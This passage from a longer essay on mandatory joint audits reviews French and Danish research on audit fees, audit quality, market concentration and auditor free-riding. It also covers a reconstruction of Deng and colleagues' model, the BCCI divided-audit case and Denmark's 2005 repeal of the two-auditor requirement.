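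Research doesn't consistently find that joint audits raise fees. Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen (2009) reported in *Assessing France's joint audit requirement* that audit fees in France were no higher than in other European countries. But IFAC compared 110 French companies in the SBF 120 share index with British companies in the FTSE 100, none of which had joint auditors. It found that in 2017 audits cost 10% to 28% more in France for all but the largest companies.

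The second auditor can't explain all of that difference, because fees also differ among countries with single audits. IFAC found that audit fees in France, as a percentage of company revenue, were about twice those in Germany, Italy and Spain. A second firm is unlikely to double the cost when the two firms divide the fieldwork. The comparisons with Britain and with Germany use different samples, but together they suggest that fees vary more between single-audit countries than the French rule is supposed to add. The rule's apparent cost therefore depends heavily on which country France is compared with.

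Fees are also an imperfect guide to how much checking takes place. Suppose a single audit takes 1,000 hours, and a joint audit needs another 150 for coordination and the cross-review. If the fee rises by 15%, it covers the extra hours at the same hourly rate. If the fee doesn't rise, the firms must either accept a lower rate or cut 150 hours of fieldwork. Equal fees for single and joint audits could therefore mean that clients get a second auditor at no extra cost or that the firms are doing less than they should.

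Biswas, Lont and colleagues (2026), in *Mandated joint audits*, argue that French companies pay higher fees because their auditors do more work, and that the companies get better audits in return. In a large sample of European companies, they found that higher audit fees in France coincided with lower audit risk. They also measured audit quality by auditors' willingness to issue going-concern opinions, and the results supported the same conclusion.

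This is the strongest recent evidence in favour of the rule, but it compares France with other countries, so other differences between them could explain the results. Stricter enforcement, for example, could lead auditors to charge more and take fewer risks, whether or not they had a partner. Some of the going-concern opinions may also have been false alarms.

### Comparing French companies with each other

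Other studies measure quality through abnormal accruals. Francis and colleagues looked at those that increase reported profit, which might arise when a company books a sale before it can be confident of payment. Among French companies, these accruals were highest at those with two smaller auditors, lower at those with one Big Four auditor and one smaller auditor, and lowest at those with two Big Four auditors.

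Every company in this comparison was subject to French law and the joint audit rule, so all of them had two auditors. The comparison can therefore show which kinds of auditor pair go with more cautious accounts, but not whether two auditors are better than one.

It is also unclear whether the Big Four caused the difference. Francis and colleagues also found that companies with more dispersed ownership and smaller family shareholdings were more likely to choose Big Four auditors. Outside shareholders in such companies may press for both cautious accounts and well-known auditors. *Mandatory joint audit and audit quality* (Garcia-Blandon, Castillo-Merino and colleagues, 2021) also cites a 2016 study by André and others, which found that the choice of pair of auditors made no difference to the size of abnormal accruals.

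### Comparing France with other countries

Researchers have to compare French companies with companies elsewhere to learn whether two auditors do better than one. Francis and colleagues found that investors valued French companies more highly than companies in Belgium, which has a similar legal system. They suggested that investors may have more confidence in accounts signed by two auditors, but said they did not know whether joint audits were actually better. André and colleagues compared French listed companies with Italian and British ones between 2007 and 2011 and found no difference in audit quality as measured by accruals.

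Garcia-Blandon and colleagues studied the large non-financial companies in the S&P Europe 350 index from 2009 to 2016. Their sample had 2,013 annual observations from 16 countries, including 282 from France. They expected any benefit of a second auditor to be easiest to see in such companies, because large and complex businesses have the most to gain from the combined expertise of two audit firms.

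Their main measure concerns working capital, which is roughly a company's stock plus its customers' unpaid bills, minus its own unpaid bills. Suppose a company had €20m of working capital last year on sales of €100m. If sales grow to €110m, the expected working capital is €22m. If the company reports €25m, the abnormal part is €3m, or 1.5% of assets for a company with €200m of assets. The researchers treated a large abnormal amount in either direction as a sign of lower quality.

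The average abnormal amount was 2.0% of assets in France and 2.6% elsewhere. The table shows how much of this gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as company size, profitability and debt. A negative number favours France. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the study's standard errors.

| French companies compared with | Observations | Difference (percentage points of assets) | 95% interval |
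|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 other countries | 2,013 | −0.47 | −1.07 to 0.14 |
| Similar companies in those countries | 565 | −0.54 | −1.38 to 0.30 |
| All except Britain and Ireland | 1,476 | −0.76 | −1.43 to −0.09 |
| Six countries with French-style civil law | 661 | −0.38 | −1.34 to 0.57 |

Garcia-Blandon and colleagues concluded that joint audits don't seem to affect quality, because the gap was statistically significant only when they excluded Britain and Ireland. They gave most weight to the last comparison because the countries in it have the legal traditions closest to France's. That choice is reasonable, but the much smaller sample makes the estimate less precise. All four estimates favour France, and all four intervals include a difference of a full percentage point, which would be large next to an average of 2.6%. The results therefore neither establish a benefit nor rule one out.

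A second test was less favourable to France. Managers like to report that profits have grown, so a suspiciously large number of companies report profits just above the previous year's. Garcia-Blandon and colleagues counted how often a company's profit rose, or its loss shrank, by no more than 2%. The odds of this were about 2.4 times as high for French companies as for the others. If 10% of comparable foreign companies reported such a small improvement, about 21% of French ones would. The difference remained large and statistically significant when they left out Britain and Ireland, and when they compared France only with the six civil-law countries.

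They took this as a sign that joint audits may even lower quality. But the French companies' sales were growing more slowly, by an average of 3.4% a year compared with 5.1% elsewhere, and this test did not adjust for growth. A slow-growing company may be more likely to land just above last year's profit without any manipulation.

A more basic problem with all of these international comparisons is that they can't separate the effect of a second auditor from that of anything else peculiar to France. In the blue-chip sample, almost every French company had two auditors and almost every foreign company had one. Adjusting for a company's size or debt doesn't remove differences in how countries enforce accounting rules or punish managers. The French rule is also much older than the data in these studies, so they can't compare French companies before and after it.

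The same caution applies to H3C's claim that France has had fewer prominent accounting scandals than similar European markets. Large frauds are rare, and a country may go a long time without one for reasons unrelated to how many auditors its companies hire.

### Whether the rule keeps more firms in the market

H2A also defends joint audits for keeping more audit firms in business. A large company that wants a Big Four auditor can hire a smaller firm alongside it, which gives the smaller firm experience of clients it could not have audited alone. Garcia-Blandon and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Kermiche and Piot, which concluded that the French rule limited market concentration.

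Even so, five networks, the Big Four and Mazars, earned 88.4% of the fees for auditing public-interest entities in France in 2024, almost the same share as in 2018. Each had between 14.6% and 23.3%, while the next largest network that H2A tracked had 3.2%. Joint audits may have helped a fifth large competitor establish itself, but they haven't created many firms of similar size.

The number of auditors with at least one public-interest client has also fallen, from 379 in 2018 to 219 in 2024, partly because there are fewer such clients. The rule has not prevented this decline, though it might have slowed it.

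The share of listed French companies with an auditor from outside the five large networks has risen somewhat in recent years. Among the French companies in the SBF 120 that H2A examined, 20 of 107 had such an auditor in 2021 and 31 of 114 did in 2024. Among the 35 French companies in the CAC 40, which covers the very largest, only one had such an auditor in 2024, compared with two in 2021.

Requiring a second auditor also reduces the choice of auditors that the rule is meant to protect. An audit firm may be unable to take on a client to which it sells advice, and IFAC points out that such conflicts become more likely when each company needs two independent firms. But losing an auditor is less disruptive when a company has two, because if one resigns or collapses, the other already knows the client and can continue the audit.

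H2A encourages the largest companies to include at least one medium-sized firm in their pair of auditors, and suggests that such firms can use local partners to cover subsidiaries abroad. This would spread the work among more firms, but it would also create more pairs in which one auditor is much bigger than the other. The smaller auditor may find it harder to check the bigger one's work.

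## Unequal partners and how the audit work is split

A company that hires one of the Big Four alongside a much smaller firm has two auditors who differ in skill, fees and what they would lose from a bad audit. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, modelled such a pair and concluded that it may do a worse audit than the big firm would alone.

The model compares audits by one big firm, by two big firms, and by a big firm with a small one. Audit quality is the precision of the evidence, or how closely it identifies the true figure. For example, two independent and equally reliable valuations of an office block give twice the precision of one.

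Deng and colleagues assume that a small firm pays more than a big one for each extra unit of precision, and that it bears less of the cost of a misstatement, such as lawsuits and lost reputation. In their model, two big firms together reach the same precision as one big firm, at lower fees. A big firm paired with a small one reaches less precision than one big firm alone. The pair's fees are also lower than the single firm's if the two partners' technology is similar and the big partner bears a large part of the misstatement cost.

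### Why two half-stakes can equal a whole one

A simple reconstruction with quadratic costs reproduces these results. Firm i gathers evidence of precision eᵢ at a cost of cᵢ·eᵢ²/2. The pair's total precision is E = e₁ + e₂, the expected loss is 1/E, and firm i bears a share sᵢ of that loss. A little more evidence reduces the loss by 1/E² per unit, so each firm keeps working until

cᵢ × eᵢ = sᵢ ÷ E².

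Dividing each firm's condition by its cost and adding the two together gives

E³ = s₁/c₁ + s₂/c₂.

One big firm with c = 1 that bears the whole loss reaches a precision of 1 and spends 0.5 on checking. Two such firms that each bear half the loss gather a precision of 0.5 each, so together they also reach 1. Each spends 0.125, for a total of 0.25, half what the single firm spends.

Each firm has half the incentive to check, but it also does half the work, and at that level an extra unit of evidence costs half as much. These two effects cancel exactly. In the earlier detection model, halving the stakes cut detection from 40% to 31%. Here, by contrast, extra evidence becomes much more valuable when the pair has little of it, which gives both firms a reason to do more.

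The two firms still free-ride, though. If each bore the full loss, E³ would be 2 and they would gather 26% more evidence. The tie also depends on how quickly costs rise. Two big firms would gather 19% more evidence than one if costs rose with the cube of effort instead of the square, but 13% less if they rose with effort to the power of 1.5.

The table adds three mixed pairs. The last column shows the fee if fees have to cover both the cost of checking and the firms' expected damages.

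| Auditors | Shares of the loss | Total precision | Checking cost | Checking cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One big firm | 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Two big firms | 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Big firm, small firm with twice its costs | 70%, 30% | 0.95 | 0.33 | 1.39 |
| Big firm, small firm with ten times its costs | 70%, 30% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 1.49 |
| Big firm, small firm with ten times its costs | 50%, 50% | 0.82 | 0.31 | 1.53 |

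The fees follow the pattern Deng and colleagues found. When the small firm's costs are ten times the big firm's, the mixed pair is cheaper than one big firm if the big firm bears 70% of the loss, but more expensive if the two split the loss equally. With an equal split, the mixed pair is cheaper only if the small firm's costs are less than about 6.4 times the big firm's.

The cost saving is the least convincing part of the model. If the last hours before an audit deadline are expensive for a single firm, as they may well be, a Big Four firm can add a second team of its own instead of bringing in a competitor. Many companies would also hire a second firm voluntarily if doing so really halved the cost of checking.

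Deng and colleagues leave out the fixed cost of coordinating two firms and acknowledge that it could outweigh the saving. Forvis Mazars, an audit firm with an interest in joint audits, estimates the extra work at 2.5% to 5% of the total cost for a large group. That is too little to cancel a 50% saving, so if joint audits cost more in practice, the saving is probably much smaller than in this example.

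### How much of the shortfall is free-riding

In the first mixed pair in the table, the small firm's costs are twice the big firm's, and the big firm bears 70% of the loss and the small firm 30%. E³ is therefore 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85, and precision falls by about 5%.

Precision falls only because the small firm has higher costs and the two firms divide the stakes. If the small firm's costs were as low as its partner's, E³ would be 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 and precision wouldn't fall. If both firms bore the full loss, E³ would be 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and they would gather 14% more evidence than one big firm, even with the small firm's higher costs.

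How much of the fall is due to free-riding therefore depends on the comparison. Two big firms with the same 70% and 30% stakes would have no shortfall, so by that comparison the small firm's costs explain all of it. But if both firms in the mixed pair had full stakes, they would gather 1.14 units of evidence rather than 0.95, so dividing the stakes reduces their evidence by 17%. The second comparison measures free-riding better because it changes the firms' incentives but not their abilities.

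The big firm also gathers less evidence, 0.78 units instead of 1, while its partner adds only 0.17. About half of the big firm's reduction comes from its smaller stake, since it would gather 0.89 units if it bore 70% of the loss and had no partner. The rest comes from relying on its partner's evidence.

Giving the big firm more of the loss therefore helps, as it did when the partner could pay only a tenth of the damages. With 90% of the loss on the big firm, precision is less than 2% below the single firm's. The lower precision saves more on checking than it adds to the expected loss, so the mixed pair can still be worthwhile unless investors and others suffer uncompensated losses of more than about twice what the auditors bear.

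### Which pairs make companies admit bad news

Evidence from France suggests the opposite. Lobo, Paugam and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of Joint Auditor Pair Composition on Conservatism*, studied how companies treated goodwill, which is roughly what a company pays for another business beyond the value of its identifiable assets. If the business later does badly, the company has to write the goodwill down. Managers have reasons to delay this, and they can often avoid it by assuming faster growth, because the test for a write-down uses their own forecasts.

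The sample covers 91 non-financial companies in the SBF 120 index from 2006 to 2009, with 316 annual observations. The researchers dropped the only two companies with two smaller auditors, so they compared companies audited by two Big Four firms with those audited by one Big Four firm and one smaller firm. The table shows how often companies recorded a write-down.

| Companies | Two Big Four auditors | One Big Four, one smaller |
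|---|---|---|
| All | 52% of 143 | 35% of 173 |
| Market value below book value | 43% of 21 | 67% of 18 |
| Return on assets in the lowest quarter | 38% of 34 | 49% of 45 |
| Operating cash flow in the lowest quarter | 41% of 29 | 52% of 50 |

Companies with two Big Four auditors recorded more write-downs overall, but fewer when their results suggested that a write-down was due. After adjusting for company size, debt, profitability and other differences, Lobo and colleagues found that poorly performing companies were more likely to record a write-down if they had a mixed pair. The gap was about 26 percentage points using either of the last two measures of performance and 29 points using market value, though the 29-point estimate was less certain. The final version, published in 2017 as *The Effect of Joint Auditor Pair Composition on Audit Quality*, found that write-downs under mixed pairs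 were also larger.

Lobo and colleagues attribute this to how the two firms share the risk. Two Big Four firms have similar reputations and assets to lose, so each may leave it to the other to confront the client. A Big Four firm paired with a small firm expects to take most of the blame. They cite the French perfume retailer Marionnaud, which was audited by KPMG and a small firm called Cofirec. In 2007 the French market regulator fined KPMG €100,000 over misstatements in the accounts for 2002 to 2004, and fined the KPMG partner on the audit €40,000. It cleared Cofirec on the grounds that the firm "had neither the resources nor the ability" to find the problems in its cross-review. H3C cited the same company as a success for joint audits, so the benefit of having two auditors there is open to dispute.

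Lobo and colleagues mainly measure whether auditors insist on bad news, while Deng and colleagues measure how much auditors know. The finding therefore contradicts the model only if audit quality consists entirely of the precision of the evidence. A mixed pair could know less and still report more of what it knows. Lobo and colleagues scored each annual report on 40 pieces of information about the write-down test, most of which accounting rules require. They reasoned that any auditor knows the rules, so a missing item reflects the auditor's independence more than its skill.

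When operating cash flow was poor, the average disclosure score was 5 points higher than at other times for companies with mixed pairs and 2 points lower for those with two Big Four auditors. Both groups then averaged about 55 out of 100. The 5-point rise is less impressive than it looks, because companies with mixed pairs disclosed less than the other group in better times.

The risk-sharing argument also depends on an equal split of the bribe. In the earlier example, two firms that split a £100,000 bribe and an £80,000 expected loss equally would both accept. A big firm that bears 70% of the loss risks £56,000 and would refuse an equal share of the bribe. But both firms would accept if the client offered the big firm £60,000 and its small partner, which risks only £24,000, the remaining £40,000. A big firm that takes most of the blame often takes most of the fees too, so it may be no harder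 to influence.

The result also calls for caution because it depends heavily on statistical adjustments. The unadjusted gap was only about 11 points for companies with low returns or low cash flow. Among companies that were not performing poorly, those with two Big Four auditors were about 16 points more likely to record a write-down. If these companies had written goodwill down earlier, they would have had less left to write down in a bad year.

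Companies also choose their auditors, and those with two Big Four firms were larger and more often listed in the United States as well. Lobo and colleagues argue that such companies usually report more cautiously anyway, which would make any advantage of mixed pairs look smaller. When they corrected statistically for this choice in their tests of general caution and disclosure, the results became stronger, but the 2013 paper reports no such correction for the write-downs.

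Other French studies reach different conclusions about which type of pair is better. Lobo and colleagues found no difference in abnormal accruals between mixed pairs and pairs of Big Four auditors, but they cite two studies with results that favour mixed pairs, one covering 177 companies in 2003 and the other based on 891 observations. Francis and colleagues found that companies with two Big Four auditors had the lowest profit-increasing accruals.

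### Does an even split of the work help?

French rules call for a balanced division of the work. In the reconstruction above, an even split is the cheapest way for two equally efficient firms to reach a given precision. If one firm's costs are twice the other's, the cheapest split gives the lower-cost firm two-thirds of the work. Without a rule, the mixed pair with 70% and 30% stakes divides the evidence about 82 to 18, which is too uneven. Requiring an equal split would slightly raise the cost of the same precision, from 0.33 to 0.34, while a two-to-one split would lower it to 0.30.

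*Joint Audits* (2018), a study of large and medium-sized listed French companies in the journal *Accounting in Europe*, found that a more balanced split of the audit work was associated with lower audit quality and higher fees. The result held in a sample restricted to the 452 observations with exactly two auditors.

The study measured audit quality by abnormal accruals and by signs of "cosmetic" changes to profits, such as nudging €19.9m up to €20m. In ordinary figures, each digit appears in the second position with a known frequency. More zeros and fewer nines than expected suggest that managers have rounded profits up.

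The higher fees contradict the model's prediction that two equally efficient firms save money by sharing the work evenly. In a mixed pair, fees might be higher because too much of the work has gone to the expensive partner. The lower quality is harder to explain by costs alone. Perhaps a firm with a clear majority of the work feels responsible for the whole audit, while two firms with equal shares leave more to each other. This would fit Lobo and colleagues' argument about risk.

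However, the study had no record of the hours each firm worked and used fee shares instead. A small firm that charges half as much per hour as its partner could do half the work and receive only a third of the fees, so some audits that looked unbalanced may have been evenly split. A company might also pay two expensive firms similar amounts because its accounts are difficult to audit. Balanced fees would then be linked to higher costs and weaker accounts even if the balance caused neither.

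The authors point out that a very uneven joint audit resembles an audit by a single firm, so they see their result as relevant to the choice between one auditor and two. It could be a reason not to add a second auditor that does a full share of the work. But every company in the sample had joint auditors, so the study can't show whether removing the smaller partner would improve the audit.

### What neither auditor could see at BCCI

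An even split is of little use if the two firms' shares don't add up to the whole company. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which regulators closed in July 1991 after discovering a huge fraud, is a notorious example. Its founder had divided it into two main banks, one headquartered in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands. Until 1987, Price Waterhouse audited the Cayman bank and Ernst & Whinney audited the Luxembourg one.

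BCCI's audit was divided between two firms rather than conducted jointly. In *The BCCI Affair*, a report to the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Senators Kerry and Brown (1992) found that neither firm "had the right to audit all BCCI operations". They wrote that this arrangement was a significant means by which the bank hid its frauds in its early years, and that neither firm objected to it for more than a decade.

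BCCI's methods included routing money in circles through its affiliates and using borrowed names to buy its own shares. Suppose that two firms each audit one part of a group, and one part secretly sends a borrower the money to repay a loan from the other. One auditor sees a payment going out, and the other sees a customer repaying on time. Unless somebody compares the two sets of records, the fraud can remain hidden however carefully each firm examines its own side. This failure therefore differs from free-riding, in which a firm makes too little effort.

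Part of the fraud was also outside the accounts that either firm was examining. According to The Independent, drawing on Lord Justice Bingham's official British inquiry, an informant pointed Price Waterhouse to ICIC Holdings, an unaudited Cayman affiliate. The bank's managers had described it as a dormant shell, but the accountants found an active company with substantial losses.

Supervision had a similar gap. *The Regulators*, another chapter of the Senate report, quotes testimony that Luxembourg's authorities did not supervise the group as a whole, because BCCI did no banking there. The chapter adds that the Cayman Islands did not regulate the banks they licensed.

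Yet the division doesn't explain everything, because a substantial part of the fraud took place in the Cayman bank, which Price Waterhouse had audited throughout. Masihur Rahman, BCCI's chief financial officer, said most of the fictitious loans there were so obvious that the bank's auditors should have caught them. Price Waterhouse replied that managers and customers had conspired to deceive it with false documents. Its British firm refused to give the senators its papers, so they had to judge its work from fragments.

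Putting one firm in charge didn't solve the problem quickly either. Price Waterhouse took over the audit of the whole group in 1987 but did not alert regulators until April 1990. According to Accountancy Age's *BCCI*, a British disciplinary body later fined the firm £150,000, plus £825,000 in costs, for failing to properly disclose the relationship between BCCI and ICIC in its 1987 to 1989 audits. Accountancy Age also reported the firm's response, which stressed that the investigation had not found that it should have rejected the accounts as a whole.

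A divided audit can also reduce a firm's stake in the parts it doesn't examine. In the United States, a lead auditor may state in its report that another firm audited part of the group and is responsible for that part. Texas McCombs' *For Divided Audit Disclosure, Benefits Can Outweigh Risks* describes research by the accounting scholar Schmidt, who found that such statements seem to give lead auditors some protection from lawsuits and make them less accountable. Only 1.46% of the audits she studied included one. Within a year, clients dismissed 11% of the auditors that made such a statement, compared with 7% of the others, so auditors that seek this protection may lose some clients.

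A genuine joint audit of BCCI would have given both firms access to the whole group and made both answerable for the combined accounts. They could have matched payments on one side of the group with receipts on the other. But cross-review would have helped only if the firms had compared the two sets of records, and a small partner like the one the French regulator excused over Marionnaud might not have been able to do that.

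## What happened when Denmark dropped the second auditor

On 1 January 2005, listed companies in Denmark became free to hire either one audit firm or two, and most then dropped their second auditor. Researchers could therefore compare audits before and after the change, and companies that dropped the second auditor with those that kept it, all under the same courts and regulators. They can't do this with large French companies, because French law requires them to have two auditors.

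### How the Danish rule wore away

Danish companies began using joint auditors in the 1930s, after financial scandals. The legal requirement was decades old when it ended, but sources give different start dates. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues date it to 1930, while H2A's *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark*, which summarises research by Fatma Jemaa, Kim Klarskov Jeppesen and Nadia Mhirsi, gives 1973.

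The law never specified how the two firms should divide the work or the fee, and one often billed more than 80% of the total. According to H2A, uneven splits became common in the 1990s, as large audit firms took over more of the market. In the extreme case, one firm did the whole audit, while the other, which Danes called a "lunch auditor", came to a few meetings, read the audit plan and the summary, and signed the opinion. A 1995 guidance note recommended that both firms take part in every stage, from planning to cross-review, but set no minimum share for either.

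France had a similar problem and dealt with it differently. According to Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues, a 1993 report found that both joint auditors belonged to the same network at about a fifth of the 100 largest French companies. The French audit profession banned the practice that year, and later rules required a balanced division of the work.

It is hard to know how many Danish second auditors did almost nothing. H2A, the French regulator, reports that lunch auditing was apparently not widespread. But the Danish Ministry of Economic and Business Affairs told the European Commission, in reply to its 2010 consultation, that only one of the two auditors had carried out the work. Both had a position to defend, since H2A wanted to show that joint audits can work and the Danish government had abolished them. A firm that earns a fifth of the fee presumably does some work for it, but probably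 not enough to check the other firm's work carefully.

A lunch auditor was almost a pure free-rider, because it collected a fee and shared responsibility for an opinion that rested on another firm's work. This may have been less risky than it sounds, since under some conditions Danish courts could divide liability according to what each firm had done. Dividing liability this way would also have weakened the lunch auditor's reason to check its partner's work.

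### Why Parliament ended it, and how quickly companies left

Parliament voted in 2001 to repeal the two-auditor requirement, after a major scandal at a listed company. According to Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues, the stated reason for the bill was unnecessarily high audit costs, and supporters also assumed that a single auditor would take a more complete view of the company. The Danish Ministry of Economic and Business Affairs later said that the requirement had not improved audit quality.

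Another worry about joint audits is that managers can play one auditor off against the other, which Deng and colleagues modelled as "opinion shopping". Having two auditors did not fully protect Danish audits from pressure by managers. Between 1984 and 1990, the company Nordisk Fjer changed its accounting principles 32 times and its auditors eight times. Managers who can replace their auditors that often have little need to set them against each other.

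According to H2A, 68% of Danish listed companies had a single auditor in 2005, the first year in which they could. The share rose to 78% in 2006, 82% in 2007 and 98% in 2019.

Companies dropped the second auditor quickly, which suggests that few boards thought it was worth the fee. This is weaker evidence of what outside investors and lenders wanted, since they don't run the company or negotiate with its auditors. If the second auditor contributed little, dropping it was sensible even for a board that cared a lot about the quality of its accounts.

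### Fees while everyone still had two auditors

Denmark first required listed companies to disclose group audit fees in 2002, three years before the repeal took effect. Thinggaard and Kiertzner (2006) used the first year of data to study what determined the fees. They concluded that having two independent auditors reduced the total fee at larger companies, most likely because the two auditors competed.

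No listed company had a single audit in 2002, so that conclusion does not compare joint audits with single ones. The version that Thinggaard and Kiertzner published in 2008 is clearer. Among 126 non-financial companies, it compares joint audits in which both firms had a substantial share with those in which one firm dominated. The balanced audits were cheaper, though again only at larger companies.

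Competition could produce this result. If both firms know a company well, either can offer to take over more of the work when the other asks for too much. A lunch auditor is no such threat, because it would have to learn the business almost from scratch.

But the fees may also have been lower because audit firms in balanced pairs relied on each other and did less work. The pattern may not hold outside Denmark. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues report that one French study found no link between balance and fees. The study of French companies discussed in the previous section found that balanced audits cost more.

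### Discounts that did not last

Holm and Thinggaard (2014), in *Leaving a joint audit system*, found that fees fell at some companies that switched to a single auditor, but only for a short time and only where one firm had already dominated the joint audit. If the second auditor had been an expensive duplicate, companies that dropped it should have made lasting savings.

This is the opposite of what we would expect if the savings came from eliminating duplicated work. Companies whose two auditors had shared the work equally had much more coordination and cross-review to cut than companies whose second auditor had done little.

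Holm and Thinggaard attribute the pattern to bargaining power. A dominant auditor had more power over its client than two equal partners did, and more reason to offer a discount at the start. This fits the 2002 evidence, since a dominant auditor that had been charging more could cut its price further. It also resembles DeAngelo's account of auditors who bid low for a client, expecting to recover the money later. Still, a temporary discount doesn't prove that dropping the second auditor saved no work. The remaining firm may have needed fewer hours and kept the savings as profit once its rival had gone.

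The result needs some caution, because an earlier draft seems to have reported the opposite. In their review, Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues describe a 2011 version covering 117 companies from 2003 to 2007, in which the discount came mainly from companies where *both* auditors had held a significant share. Either the finding changed between versions or the review described it wrongly. If these companies switched at the same rate as the whole market, only about 80 had a single auditor in 2005. Dividing them by how their old auditors shared the work leaves groups so small that a few companies could change the result.

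Cédric Lesage, Nicole Ratzinger-Sakel and Jaana Kettunen, who also helped to write that review, carried out the longest-running Danish comparison. The published version of 2017 covers non-financial listed companies from 2002 to 2010 and finds that joint audits were associated with higher fees. The gap narrowed over time, as one would expect if introductory discounts caused part of it.

The draft and the final article differ here too. The 2012 draft had 582 observations for the full period (presumably one per company per year) and found no effect on total fees, which combine the audit fee with whatever the company paid its auditors for other services. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues therefore suspected that companies had moved some costs from one category to the other. In the published version, the higher fees for joint audits held up under alternative measures. But the fee categories were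 unreliable throughout, because companies reported two kinds of fee until 2007 and four from 2008, and they didn't all count the same services as auditing.

### No visible change in the accounts

Lesage and his co-authors found no statistically significant link between joint audits and abnormal accruals. They concluded that better audits could not explain the higher fees. Their conclusion did not change when they also checked whether companies were suspiciously likely to just reach an earnings target. Going-concern opinions and corrected accounts would have been other useful measures of audit quality, but both were too rare in Denmark to analyse.

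Holm and Thinggaard (2018), in *From joint to single audits*, compared audits by a single Big Four firm with joint audits by either two Big Four firms or one Big Four firm and a smaller one. In data for 2005 to 2007, they found no difference in abnormal accruals between the single audits and either kind of joint audit.

They also surveyed Danish finance directors, most of whom thought that a single Big Four firm did as good an audit as either kind of pair. Finance directors know better than outsiders how thoroughly the auditors asked questions. But they can't count the errors that nobody found, and the auditors are checking their work. Directors who had recently helped to drop an auditor also had a reason to believe that nothing was lost.

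The three years in the accruals test may be too few to reveal a gradual decline in audit quality. A firm that stayed on as sole auditor in 2005 already knew the client, and perhaps still had its former co-auditor's view of the difficult areas. If the main value of a second firm is to stop the first from growing too comfortable with the client's managers, as the French regulator argues, the effect of losing it would appear slowly.

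### How good a natural experiment it was

The main difficulty is that companies chose when to drop their second auditor. Suppose auditing a simple company costs 1m kroner and auditing a complicated one costs 1.5m, whether one firm does it or two. If the simple companies drop their second auditor first, joint audits will look 50% more expensive even though the second auditor adds nothing to the cost. Researchers can adjust for company size and other things they can measure, but not for a board's private doubts about its accounts.

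The companies that kept joint auditors seem to have differed from those that didn't. According to Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues, Holm and Thinggaard found in another Danish draft from 2012 that companies that voluntarily kept joint auditors paid lower fees for non-audit services. These companies may already have been more concerned about their auditors' independence.

The same review reports two Nordic studies of voluntary joint audits, which differ on fees. A study of 715 listed companies in Denmark, Finland and Sweden in 2007 found that those with voluntary joint audits paid lower fees. A Swedish study covering 2001 to 2007 found higher fees, along with lower abnormal accruals and better credit ratings. Companies that volunteer for a second auditor may keep better accounts anyway, so the Swedish result doesn't establish that the second auditor improves the accounts.

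International accounting standards also became compulsory for the group accounts of listed companies across the European Union in 2005, just as the Danish rule ended, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two changes. New accounting rules can alter a company's accruals without any change in audit quality. They also give auditors more work at first, which could have raised fees as single audits became common and hidden part of any saving. Lesage and his co-authors tried to address this by analysing companies that had adopted the new standards separately from those that hadn't.

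The rules for auditors were also changing. In *Effects of New Audit Regulation on Auditor´s Perceptions by Independence Issues*, Kiertzner (2007) compared questionnaire surveys from 1995 and 2005 to study how new regulation had affected auditors in Denmark. In a master's thesis, *En undersøgelse af børsnoterede selskabers revisionshonorar i perioden 2002-2009*, Andersen set out to estimate how the repeal and new international accounting and auditing standards affected audit fees at Danish listed companies from 2002 to 2009.

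The financial crisis then affected the later years, because falling sales and large write-downs change accruals, and struggling companies press their auditors for lower fees. By 2008 only about 10% of the companies in the Lesage sample still had joint auditors, leaving few to compare with the rest. The Big Four's share of the sample also grew after the repeal, so some companies changed the type of auditor as well as the number.

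Parliament could have avoided most of these problems with a lottery, letting a random half of listed companies drop their second auditor in 2005 and making the rest wait until 2010. Both groups would have faced the new standards and the crisis, and neither would have chosen its own date. Researchers could then have compared all the companies allowed to drop an auditor, including those that kept both, with all those made to wait, so that boards' choices did not distort the comparison.

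Without a lottery, researchers could compare the change in Denmark with the change at similar companies in Sweden or Finland, which adopted the same accounting standards in the same year. If fees rose by 4% in Denmark and by 12% in Sweden, the repeal might have reduced the rise in Danish fees by about eight percentage points. This comparison would account for the effects of the accounting standards and much of the crisis, but not for anything else that happened only in Denmark.

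### What equal quality says about free-riding

The lack of a significant difference does not rule out a real one, especially in so small a market. Suppose, for illustration, that abnormal accruals have a standard deviation of 5% of assets and that 250 of the 582 observations are joint audits. The 95% interval for a simple difference would then be about ±0.8 percentage points. The comparison of France with 15 other countries found a gap of only about 0.5 points in France's favour, so a study of this size could easily miss a similar effect.

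Even if single and joint audits were exactly equal in quality, the firms may have been free-riding. In the reconstruction of Deng and colleagues' model, two big firms that split the loss only match the audit quality of one big firm, but they would do better if each bore the whole loss. A researcher comparing single and joint audits would then find no difference, because free-riding had cancelled the benefit of the second firm.

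The same result would follow if the second firm had never done much. A company that dismissed such a firm lost a signature but kept the auditor that had been doing the work, so its accounts should look the same afterwards. That would be true even if two hard-working auditors could have done better than one.

A more informative test would group companies by how their auditors had divided the work before 2005, as Holm and Thinggaard did for fees. If a second auditor that does its share improves the accounts, their quality should fall when a company drops one of two auditors that split the work evenly, and hardly change when it drops one that did little. If the auditors that split the work evenly had relied heavily on each other, quality might even rise once one of them had sole responsibility. Records of each firm's hours would be better still, because they would show whether the remaining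 auditor began to check more once it was alone.

In 2013 Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues were still calling for laboratory experiments to test whether one joint auditor relies on the other's work. The Danish results count against the idea that requiring two signatures is enough to make accounts much better. They are less informative about the French system, which also regulates how much of the work each firm must do.

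## Why measures of audit quality do not settle the question

Free-riding is a fall in effort, but most studies of joint audits examine only the final accounts or audit report. If a second auditor makes the first less thorough but more honest, the two effects can cancel, and even a perfect measure of audit quality would show no change. In *Audit Regulations, Audit Market Structure, and Financial Reporting Quality*, Bleibtreu and Stefani (2021) consider it unsurprising that studies of the effects of audit rules disagree, because the rules often change auditors' incentives in several ways at once.

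Researchers don't have a perfect measure. They use proxies, and each one can mislead in its own way.

### Abnormal accruals and earnings targets

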